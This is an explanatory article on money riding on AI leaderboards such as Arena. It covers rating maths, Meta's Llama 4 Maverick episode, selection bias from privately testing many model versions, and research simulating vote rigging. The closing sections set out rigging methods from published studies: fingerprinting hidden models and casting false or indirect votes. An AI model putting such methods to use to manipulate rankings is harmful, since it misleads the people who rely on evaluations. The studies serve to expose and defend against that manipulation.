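# Financial stakes in AI leaderboards and the gaming of evaluations

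## How AI models are ranked and who gains from a high rank

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of artificial intelligence systems. Most entries on the best-known leaderboards are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some leaderboards rank models by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed test or measuring procedure, and others by users' votes. Developers cite their models' rankings when they announce them, and customers and investors who cannot test dozens of models themselves use the rankings instead.

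Once people act on a ranking, a high place on it is valuable, and someone may try to get one by gaming the leaderboard. Gaming means raising a score or rank without improving what the score should measure. How tempting this is depends on how the ranking works and who gains if it changes.

### Fixed question sets and pairwise votes

The older kind of leaderboard gives every model the same questions, and a program marks the answers against a key. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GSM-8K consists of school-level arithmetic problems. Each test yields a percentage, so a leaderboard that covers many tests needs a rule for combining them. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compare four such rules: the average score, the median score, the average share of rivals a model beats on each test, and a majority rule that puts A above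 B if A does better on more of the tests. The choice of rule can decide the winner. A model that scores 95, 60 and 60 on three tests has a higher average than one that scores 70, 65 and 65, but it loses under the majority rule because it does worse on two of the three tests.

Exams of this kind are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that the questions stay the same, so over time they leak into the text on which developers train new models. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Many ordinary requests, such as writing a wedding speech, also have no single correct answer to mark against.

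Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks AI models by letting users ask their own questions and vote on the answers. A company of the same name runs the site. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues launched it as an academic project with a ranking of nine models based on about 4,700 votes (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). By November 22, 2026, its main text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

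### One vote, from prompt to score

A user types any request into the site. Arena picks two models, hides their names and shows their answers side by side. The user can keep chatting with both before voting for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal do not affect the ranking. Because a voter could ask a model who made it, Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that named a model or company.

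Arena does not pair models entirely at random. Its rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least one publicly available model in every battle and only public models in at least 20% of battles. The rest can include unreleased models under code names. Some pairs therefore meet more often than others, and Arena reweights the votes to correct for this. A public model joins the leaderboard once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

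In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that had started as ordinary one-model chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It had already been turning 10% of those chats into battles. These votes favored the model on the left of the screen and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to, so Arena added terms to its statistical model to account for both biases.

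That statistical model is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise votes into one score per competitor. A plain win rate would not do, because a model that had met only weak opponents would look better than it is. Bradley-Terry gives each model a strength, *s*, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

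Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Each vote shifts the whole fit slightly, and an unexpected win shifts it more than an expected one. The version that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS, the academic group behind the site at the time, had previously used Elo ratings, the chess system, in which recent games weigh more than old ones. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but most AI models stay the same after release, so the order of the votes should not matter.

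Only differences in strength affect the predictions, which leaves the zero point and the unit free. Arena chose numbers that look like chess ratings. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a paper that ranks models on the same scale, writes out the conversion from strength *s* to rating *R*:

$$R = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,s, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Arena says it multiplies model strengths by 400 and adds 1000, which produces the same scale if the strengths are in base-10 logarithms. Arena calls this change purely cosmetic.

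The formula also runs backward, from a win rate to a gap in points. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, reported in March 2026 that Arena's 1st-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the 20th. The odds are 0.58 to 0.42, or 1.38 to 1, and so the gap is

$$400 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{0.58}{0.42}\right) \approx 56 \text{ points.}$$

Users who compared the top model with the one in 20th place preferred the lower-ranked model 42% of the time. The gaps were even smaller on November 22, 2026, when first and second place were 7 points apart on the main text leaderboard and 1 point apart in the software category (Arena, 2026).

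| Gap in points | Chance that the higher model wins | Where the gap occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 1st over 2nd, software category, November 2026 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 1st over 2nd, all text battles, November 2026 |
| 34 | 54.9% | 1st over 15th, all text battles, November 2026 |
| 56 | 58.0% | 1st over 20th, March 2026 |

### Why small gaps make rank noisy

Every score is an estimate from a sample of votes, like an opinion poll. If a model wins about half its battles, 1,000 votes give its win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, or about 22 Arena points near the middle of the scale. Halving the error takes four times as many votes. In the March example, adjacent places in the top 20 were about 3 Arena points apart on average, so the error on a new model's score could span several places in each direction. Hays and colleagues put the typical number of votes at thousands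 to tens of thousands per model, but only tens to hundreds for any particular pair.

Arena's live table lists a rank spread beside each model's rank, which is the range of ranks consistent with the error bars. Arena defines the best rank in the range as the one the model would hold if its true score were at the top of its error bar and every rival's were at the bottom, and the worst rank as the reverse. In one version of the table, the model in 15th place had 4,741 votes, a score of 1490 ± 9, and a spread from 7th to 33rd. Even so, the table gives every model a different rank.

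In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that chance alone can separate identical models by several places. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The error bars ran to about 20 points on each side and overlapped, so the gap was within the expected error.

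More votes would shrink this kind of error but would not remove a consistent bias, whether it comes from the voters or from a model tuned to the tastes of people who vote on Arena. Near the top of the board, a small bias can be enough to change the order. A 7-point lead corresponds to one percentage point of win rate, so anyone who can move a model's win rate by slightly more than that can change which model is first.

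### Who gains from a high rank

A high rank most obviously benefits the model's developer, which may win customers, press coverage and recruits. Hays and colleagues treat developers as competing to be first in many classes at once, such as models below a certain price or "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. That would explain why companies enter models that have no chance of topping the overall table. A developer's employees gain to the extent that their pay, shares or professional standing depend on the model's reception, and its investors gain if a high rank raises the value of their stake.

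Arena, the company that runs the ranking, says it supports itself by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Some of its income therefore comes from companies it ranks. It needs people to care about the ranking, whichever model comes first.

Members of the last group may have no tie to the developer or the ranking company. They trade on prediction markets, exchanges where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents means traders collectively put the chance at about 60%. A buyer at that price makes 40 cents if the event happens and loses 60 cents if it does not, before fees. The person on the other side has in effect paid 40 cents for a "no" contract. Either can sell before the deadline if the price moves in their favor. At the deadline, the exchange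 checks the settlement source, the published figure or page used to determine the outcome under the contract's rules, and pays the holders on the winning side.

The payout depends on what the settlement source shows. Some contracts on which company has the best AI model use a leaderboard as that source, so a trader can profit from a model's rank even if the model isn't good. The trader also has a motive for outcome manipulation, which means changing the event or figure that decides the bet rather than moving the price of the bet itself. The payout is all or nothing, so a contract on first place in Arena's software category would have paid as much for the one-point lead of November 22 as for a lead of 100 points.

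### How much a rank is worth

Traders' contracts tie money directly to rank. For developers, the evidence of a link between rank and money is much weaker, and several frequently repeated claims about it are only assertions. Willison (2025), a blogger who covers AI, wrote that "billions of dollars of investment" now depend on evaluations using Arena's scores, but gave no data. Gordienko and colleagues cite a 2024 survey to support their statement that leaderboard rank "correlates with commercial adoption", but their own work measures how difficult it is to rig a benchmark. Hays and colleagues write that consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as credible and economically relevant, citing two articles and a company's post. That is reasonable evidence that people pay attention to the rankings, but it includes no estimate of how much a higher rank increases sales or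 funding.

Even a strong correlation between rank and sales would not show that a high rank increases sales, because a better model should rank higher and sell more whether or not buyers look at the leaderboard. Comparing models with nearly equal scores could help separate the effect of rank from that of quality. Models a point or two apart are almost equal in quality as Arena measures it, and chance largely decides which one ranks higher. If the higher-ranked model sold noticeably more, the rank itself would be the likely reason.

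Developers' behavior is some indirect evidence that a high rank is valuable. They supply Arena with unreleased models under code names and test different variants there, which they would have less reason to do if nobody cared about the results. But Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help improve their models, so they may be doing it as much for the feedback as for the rank. It seems safe to conclude that developers think a high rank is valuable, but any estimate of how much it is worth would be much less certain.

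### When gaming pays

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote, as Singh and colleagues quote him, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The more familiar wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone has much to gain from a leaderboard, a high score is decent evidence of a good model, because building a good model is the main way to get a high score. Rewarding the score also rewards every other way of raising it, and some of those ways are easier than building a better model.

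Whether a particular attempt is worth making comes down to a comparison. Gaming pays when the added chance of success times the prize exceeds the cost plus the expected penalty:

$$\Delta p \times V > C + q \times F$$

Here Δ*p* is how much the gaming raises the chance of success, *V* is the prize, *C* is the cost of the attempt, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty if caught. As an invented example, suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that will each pay one dollar if a certain model is first, and could raise the chance of that from 40% to 60%. The added chance is worth 2,000 dollars. If the attempt costs 500 dollars and carries a 5% risk of a 20,000-dollar penalty, the right-hand side is 1,500 dollars, so the attempt is profitable on average. With half as many contracts, the gain would be only 1,000 dollars, and the attempt would lose money on average. The condition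 describes the incentive for someone who cares only about average returns. Many people would refuse to cheat for any amount of money, and others would be deterred by a small risk of a ruinous penalty.

Each term varies with the leaderboard and with who might game it. Δ*p* is large in a close race, where a small push can change the winner, but the same push has almost no effect when the leader is 200 points ahead. Traders can raise *V* by buying more contracts, if enough people will sell to them, whereas a developer can't change the commercial value of first place. *C* depends partly on how the leaderboard combines its scores. For a version of MMLU with 22 models, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of the 57 subjects a developer would have to include in a model's training to rank it first. The median was 16 subjects if the leaderboard used average scores and 44.5 if it used the average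 share of rivals beaten. Training on more of the test raises *C*, and it also raises *q* because detection becomes more likely.

The penalty for gaming a rank can also be close to zero, because some methods break no rule. Arena allows developers to test several variants of a model before releasing one. A developer that publishes only the best-scoring variant risks little more than criticism if outsiders find out.

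## Llama 4 and the private testing of many versions

In early April 2025 Meta released two language models that anyone could download, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick quickly took second place on Arena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, cited the result in the launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, writing that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417.

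Meta had customized the model it entered on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to please human raters. This was a different model from the Maverick that Meta had released, so anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a model that had no Arena score yet.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for public review and said it was adding the downloadable version to the site and updating its rules.

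According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was tuned for chat. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions. In Meta's defense, heise online pointed out that Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But heise online found no notice that the score did not apply to the freely available model.

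By April 12 the downloadable Maverick was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that this put it behind older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many of the models between second and 32nd place had nearly equal scores, so the drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of 101 at launch on a separate index of AI capabilities. The two lists cover different models, but neither ranks the released model second.

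Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was not a neutral source, since he was on bad terms with Meta and about to start another company. But Meta's own announcement had already shown that it used a different model for Arena.

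### 27 hidden models

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta had on Arena that spring. Arena lets developers test privately by collecting leaderboard votes on unreleased model versions under hidden names. To measure how much private testing was happening, Singh and colleagues studied the leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025, using records of about 2 million battles that covered 243 public models from 42 developers.

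Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to find the hidden models another way. Between January and March 2025, their script collected 5,864 battles on the site, about 150 a day, and asked the models in each one who they were. Arena filters out such conversations, so the votes should not have affected the ranking. As a precaution, the script also voted only for ties.

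The researchers attributed 27 hidden models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. No academic lab had any. The researchers identified the models by their answers about their own origin, which aren't very reliable. Several hidden entries that belonged to Arena gave their identity as ChatGPT. So the researchers looked for consistent answers, left 14 models unattributed and invited developers to correct them. Arena did not dispute the count of 27 in its point-by-point reply.

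The count does not show how Meta chose among the 27. Singh and colleagues could not see the hidden models' scores, and some of the entries may have been different models rather than versions of Maverick. There is no direct evidence of why Meta picked the experimental Maverick, though a reasonable guess is that voters liked it, since Meta had tuned it to appeal to them.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm. Cohere builds language models that compete on Arena, and the authors disclose that they began the study after one of their own models seemed to be getting too few battles. This conflict of interest is a reason to look closely at how they frame their results, though others can check most of the counts.

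Singh and colleagues call the testing of multiple versions an "unstated policy" that favored a few large companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on March 1, 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked if Arena had capacity, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were part of the researchers' own experiment, and Cohere had never used private testing before that.

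Both sides are partly right. Arena had published rules for private testing, but in the same reply it promised to state explicitly, in a future version of the rules, that developers could test several model versions at once. A smaller developer reading the rules could easily have missed the option. Willison knew that Arena previewed unreleased models but was surprised by the scale. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

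### What picking the best score adds

Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest score raises the published score on average, even if the versions are identical. Each score is the model's true strength plus some random error. The highest score probably includes a positive error, so on average it overstates the model's strength.

The size of the effect depends on the number of copies, *N*, and on the standard error of each score, *s*. The best of *N* scores falls below a given value only if all *N* of them do. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected excess is

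$$E[\text{best score}] - \text{true score} = s \times m_N, \qquad m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*. For 10 copies *m* is 1.54, and for 27 copies it is 2.00. A standard error of 10 Arena points corresponds to about 1,200 votes per copy, a little above Arena's minimum of 1,000. The best of 10 identical copies would then score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20.

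| Identical copies tested | Expected excess, about 1,200 votes each | Expected excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

A 20-point gain raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to only 52.9%. But scores in the top 20 were so close in March 2026 that 20 points made a difference of about seven places.

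The first few copies add the most. Going from 1 copy to 10 adds 15 points at the lower vote count, and going from 10 to 50 adds only 7 more. A limit on private versions would therefore have to be low to make much difference. Singh and colleagues suggest a maximum of three at a time, which would still leave an expected excess of about 8 points.

The experiment with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 17 points apart, fits this arithmetic. With error bars as wide as theirs, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

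### Luck and real differences

Developers usually test versions that differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each of which beat the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. The error bars overlapped only slightly, so some of the 38-point gap probably came from a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

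The paper is inconsistent about how much a developer can gain this way. One summary gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena had disputed the larger figure in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, arguing that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an assumed spread and that this assumption determined the result. Arena's own simulation, which used identical copies and started from real battles, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

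Arena and Singh and colleagues nearly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues estimate about 18 points for the same 50 copies and 3,000 votes, using an approximation that runs somewhat high; the exact formula gives 14. Their larger figures assume that the versions really differ in strength. Arena doesn't count the gain from those differences as bias, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

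The two parts can be separated. Suppose the true strengths of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, and each score has a standard error of 10. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22.4 \text{ points,}$$

and the top score should be about 45 points above the average version's true strength. Luck accounts for 10²/(20² + 10²), or one fifth, of that gain. About 9 points are error, and the other 36 reflect a version that voters really do prefer.

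### Whether fresh votes remove the bias

Arena's main answer to the charge of selection bias is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. Fresh votes do not favor the chosen version just because it was lucky before, so they pull the score back toward its true value. How fast this happens depends on whether the old votes still count. If they do, the remaining bias is roughly

$$\text{initial bias} \times \frac{\text{old votes}}{\text{old votes} + \text{fresh votes}}.$$

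If the best of 27 identical copies had 1,200 private votes and an expected excess of 20 points, that excess would fall to 10 points after 1,200 fresh votes, 7.5 after 2,000, and 2 after 10,800. If Arena instead dropped the private votes and calculated the score only from fresh ones, the expected excess would be zero from the start, though the first scores would be less precise.

In its 2025 reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. If a developer tested 27 identical copies of a model and released the one with the highest score, luck would still inflate that score by about 7.5 points when the label came off, slightly more than first place's lead over second in November 2026. The best of 10 copies would get no label, although its score would be expected to be 15 points too high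 at launch.

Arena is right that the effect of luck on a score fades, but a developer gets much of the benefit of a high score at launch. Meta included its Arena score in the model's announcement. A correction weeks later does not undo the press coverage or purchases that followed from the first score.

Fresh votes also don't remove the other 36 points of the gain in the earlier example. They can only confirm that voters like the chosen version. Whether that part of the gain is a problem depends on what the score is meant to measure.

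### Unequal data and quiet removals

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every request users send to that model. Testing more versions brings in more requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 models under open-source licenses shared 8.9%.

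Arena replied that open models had a 40.9% share, and that the researchers' 8.8% figure left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The two open categories in the published paper add up to 38.6%, so the two sides' totals differ little when the models are grouped the same way.

Arena and the researchers still disagree about how to divide up the battles. In the researchers' sample, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a small company, exceeded 3.3%. These daily peaks are rough because they come from as few as 100 battles. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to make the site more useful. The policy is sensible for a chat site, but it gives the most feedback to the companies that are already ahead.

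The feedback is useful partly because users repeat requests. Of the requests that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with the same budget, using Arena conversations for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

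| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. The MMLU result is weak support for that, because training on chat conversations would probably not improve a model's recall of facts anyway. The trained models may have become better at conversation in general.

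Arena correctly objected that the experiment could not show a 112% gain on Arena itself, because it used ArenaHard, a fixed test scored by an AI judge rather than by human votes. The researchers had anticipated this objection by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings. But developers had not necessarily trained the models behind that correlation on similar requests, and the correlation can break down once they do. The experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data helps a model on Arena, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much, and it isn't evidence that any particular company trained on the data for that purpose.

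The paper's last charge is that Arena stopped giving most models battles without announcing it. Between March 3 and April 23, 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged 10 battles or fewer, while Arena's official list of retired models had 47 names. By the researchers' count, Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. These rates differ less than the dispute might suggest, and the lack of notice seems the more serious problem.

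Removing models can distort a ranking because the requests on Arena change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, and shifted the mix of tasks halfway through 2,000 battles. When they also removed one model at that point, the final order of the four changed, because the Bradley-Terry model counted old wins on one kind of task as evidence about the other. Real distortions are probably smaller, since the simulated win rates were extreme: one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. Arena accepted the criticism about notice, and under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* it began recording retired models in a public list on June 15, 2025.

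### Tailoring a model to voters

A developer that studies what Arena's voters like and builds a model to match is not necessarily cheating. Any company that competes for customers does something similar. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model this kind of competition. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding, math and creative writing, and tries to maximize its average win rate minus its costs:

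$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - c(x_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of developers, θ*ᵢₖ* is developer *i*'s strength in capability *k*, and σ turns a gap in strength into a chance of winning, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The weight *wₖ* is the importance of capability *k* in the evaluation, and *c* is the cost of the total investment *xᵢ*. A developer invests in a capability until further investment costs more than the extra wins are worth. If the evaluation's organizers double the weight on creative writing, each improvement there becomes worth twice as much to every developer.

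This model has no sampling error and no hidden versions to discard, so developers can win more often only by building something that beats its rivals more often. It therefore describes tailoring without cheating, and it still predicts that developers will follow whatever the evaluation rewards. Whoever sets the weights is then partly responsible for what developers build. On Arena, the weights depend on the mix of people who vote and the requests they make.

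Raman and colleagues compared the predictions with Arena scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained an extra 4.8 points there (a catch-up coefficient of 0.48). The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to measure. One would expect this pattern if developers used the leaderboard to decide where to invest, but also if catching up is easier than leading, and the researchers don't claim that the leaderboard caused it.

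They also found that models' scores had moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. A lucky gain of 20 points therefore moved a model past more competitors in 2026 than it would have in 2024. Ordinary competition like this makes cheating more rewarding, even if cheating becomes no easier.

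Arena measures which answers people prefer in blind comparisons, so a version that people really do prefer has earned its score, whether the developer produced it by training or found it by testing 27 candidates. Submitting several identical copies and keeping the highest score is gaming, because the model is no better. Singh and colleagues also treat tuning for Arena as overfitting, because many readers use the score as a guide to general quality. Readers should be warned about this, but calling it gaming would treat developers as cheats when they had only improved what Arena measures.

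When Meta launched Llama 4, it was wrong to advertise the score of an experimental version of Maverick that it did not release. Tuning a model for conversation was within the rules, and second place would have been a fair result if Meta had released that version. Labeling the entry "Experimental" made this less deceptive, but few people choosing a model would have understood from the label that the score did not apply to the version they could download.

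### Arena's current rules

Under Arena's current rules, a developer may get a score on the leaderboard at launch, before the official release, but it must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. It must also commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. These conditions were already in the April 30, 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

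The rules on private testing are looser. Under the current policy, Arena gives each unreleased version its own code name and collects at least 1,000 votes on it, unless the developer withdraws the version first. Arena then shares the results privately and takes the version off the site. Developers may test as many versions as Arena's system can handle, and the policy does not require anyone to publish the number of versions or their scores. A model gets a public score under its official name only if the developer decides to release it and it meets Arena's other requirements.

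Arena defends withholding scores by saying that it has always published results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick was an exception, whether or not Arena knew it at the time. The rule makes sense because a ranking full of models that nobody can use would be less helpful to most readers. But Arena could publish the withheld scores on a separate page, so readers could see whether a model was the best of 2 versions or of 27.

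When a privately tested model goes public, its score is now preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", however many versions the developer tried. This rule is broader than the 2025 plan, which covered only developers with more than 10 versions, but it is vaguer. Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the private votes still count. A developer can still enter several clones, identical or nearly identical copies of one model, and release the one that scores highest by chance. Arena, which earns money from the developers it ranks, has not limited this practice. Hays and colleagues have proposed a ranking rule meant to remove the advantage it gives.

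## Experiments on rigging a vote-based leaderboard

Private testing raises a model's score with votes from people who don't know which model they are judging. Anyone who can use Arena's website can also try to raise a model's score by voting for it regardless of the quality of its answers. They don't need a model to submit, so both developers and traders who have bet on the ranking can try this.

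Three research groups have estimated how many false votes it takes to change an AI model's rank. All three worked offline, adding false votes to a copy of real Arena votes and refitting the Bradley-Terry model to see how the ranking changed.

### Recognizing a hidden model

Someone rigging Arena's votes first has to work out which hidden model wrote which answer. Models have writing habits that can identify them even when their names are hidden. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models and could tell a chosen model's answers from the others' with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. Three of the paper's 13 authors were on the Arena team, which had learned of the weakness from the other authors in August 2024.

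A rigger doesn't have to recognize the target model every time. In one simulation, a rigger who always recognized it needed 1,246 false votes to lift it 50 places. With 90% accuracy, the number rose only to 1,383.

### Voting only for the target

The researchers ran their simulations on a platform provided by the Arena team, using 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users. Their simulated rigger recognized the target model 95% of the time, voted for it whenever it seemed to appear, and left every other battle without voting. They counted both the false votes and all the battles the rigger had to start.

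| Change in rank | Model's real votes | False votes | Battles started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 2,443 | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 2,443 | 1,304 | 85,000 |

An attacker spends most battles waiting for the target model to appear. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 5th place to 1st took about 66 battles for every false vote.

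According to the paper's abstract, changing the leaderboard takes roughly a thousand votes, but the individual results vary widely. The text gives a figure of fewer than 1,000 votes for moving a model by one place, while the paper's results for one-place moves range from 126 to 3,125. The highest figure is for pushing GPT-4o down from 3rd to 4th. GPT-4o already had 77,509 votes, so each new one changed its score very little. The model in 129th place had so few votes that it could climb 50 places with less than half the false votes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed to climb four.

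Pushing the leader to second place took 557 votes, fewer than the 696 needed to lift the second-placed model to first. A trader can bet against the leader or on a challenger, and would presumably choose whichever outcome was easier to rig.

### How a vote between two models lifts a third

A rigger can also use battles that don't include the target model. Suppose models A and B have never met, but each has played 100 battles against model C. A won 60 and B won 62, so B ranks first. Four false votes for C over B would lower B's win rate to 59.6%, which would put A first.

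| | Record against C | Lead over C | Record after four false votes | New lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 wins, 40 losses | 70 points | 60 wins, 40 losses | 70 points |
| B | 62 wins, 38 losses | 85 points | 62 wins, 42 losses | 68 points |

A is now first, although it took part in none of the four battles. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the change can also be described as A and C both rising relative to B. C looks stronger because it beat B more often, and this makes A look stronger too because A has a good record against C.

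A rigger who voted only for A would have needed six extra wins over C to put A first. Each false win for C over B had a larger effect because C was the underdog. On a real leaderboard, each model has been compared with many others, so a single vote between B and C affects A much less, but a rigger gets far more chances to cast such a vote.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) built the method in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* on this effect. Arena had more than 190 models at the time, so any given model appeared in only about 1% of battles. Their simulated rigger votes in every battle and chooses whichever result helps the target model most. They used about 1.7 million votes on 129 models and set aside a tenth of the votes to simulate other users voting at the same time.

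In the easiest version of the test, the rigger knew every model's name and had the full voting history. The researchers tried to promote six models that started at about 92nd place on average. With 5,000 battles, voting in every battle raised the target five places, and voting only when the target appeared raised it one. With 50,000 battles, the gains were 22 and 13 places.

Min and colleagues say in their abstract that "hundreds of" new votes are enough to improve a ranking. That is plausible for a gain of one place in a crowded part of the table, but their breakdown by number of votes starts at 5,000. Their figure also isn't directly comparable to the thousand votes in the other paper, because they count every battle in which the rigger takes part. The comparable figure from the other paper is the 206,000 battles needed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the 3,127 votes.

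Their method still raised the target five or six places when the target never appeared in a battle, and four to six when the rigger could not identify the models in half of the battles. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place. The researchers also trained a program to distinguish 25 models and tested it on real answers from three of them, obtained through Arena. It correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers.

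The method did much less for the leading models. In a further test on 22 models, many of them near the top, the average gain was about two places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 5th to 4th and GPT-4o mini stayed 4th. One older version of GPT-4 climbed from 12th to 5th, but the results give little evidence that a few hundred votes could have put any chosen model first.

### Larger gains on a smaller leaderboard

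*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) reported larger gains from adding up to 10,000 false votes, about a tenth of the total, to a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. One strategy recalculated the scores before each vote to find the choice that would most help the target model. It lifted models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 gained more than ten. A much simpler strategy, voting for the target when it appeared and for the weaker model when it didn't, lifted models by up to 15 places and brought more of them into the top five. Gains of two or three places usually required fewer than 2,000 false votes.

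These results assume that the rigger can identify the models. When the researchers tested this separately, their methods were right more than 80% of the time for nearly all the open-weight models they tried, but only 40% to 50% of the time for three OpenAI models, compared with 25% for guessing. Huang, Nasr and colleagues did better with commercial models, so the lower figure may be due more to a simpler method than to the OpenAI models being harder to identify.

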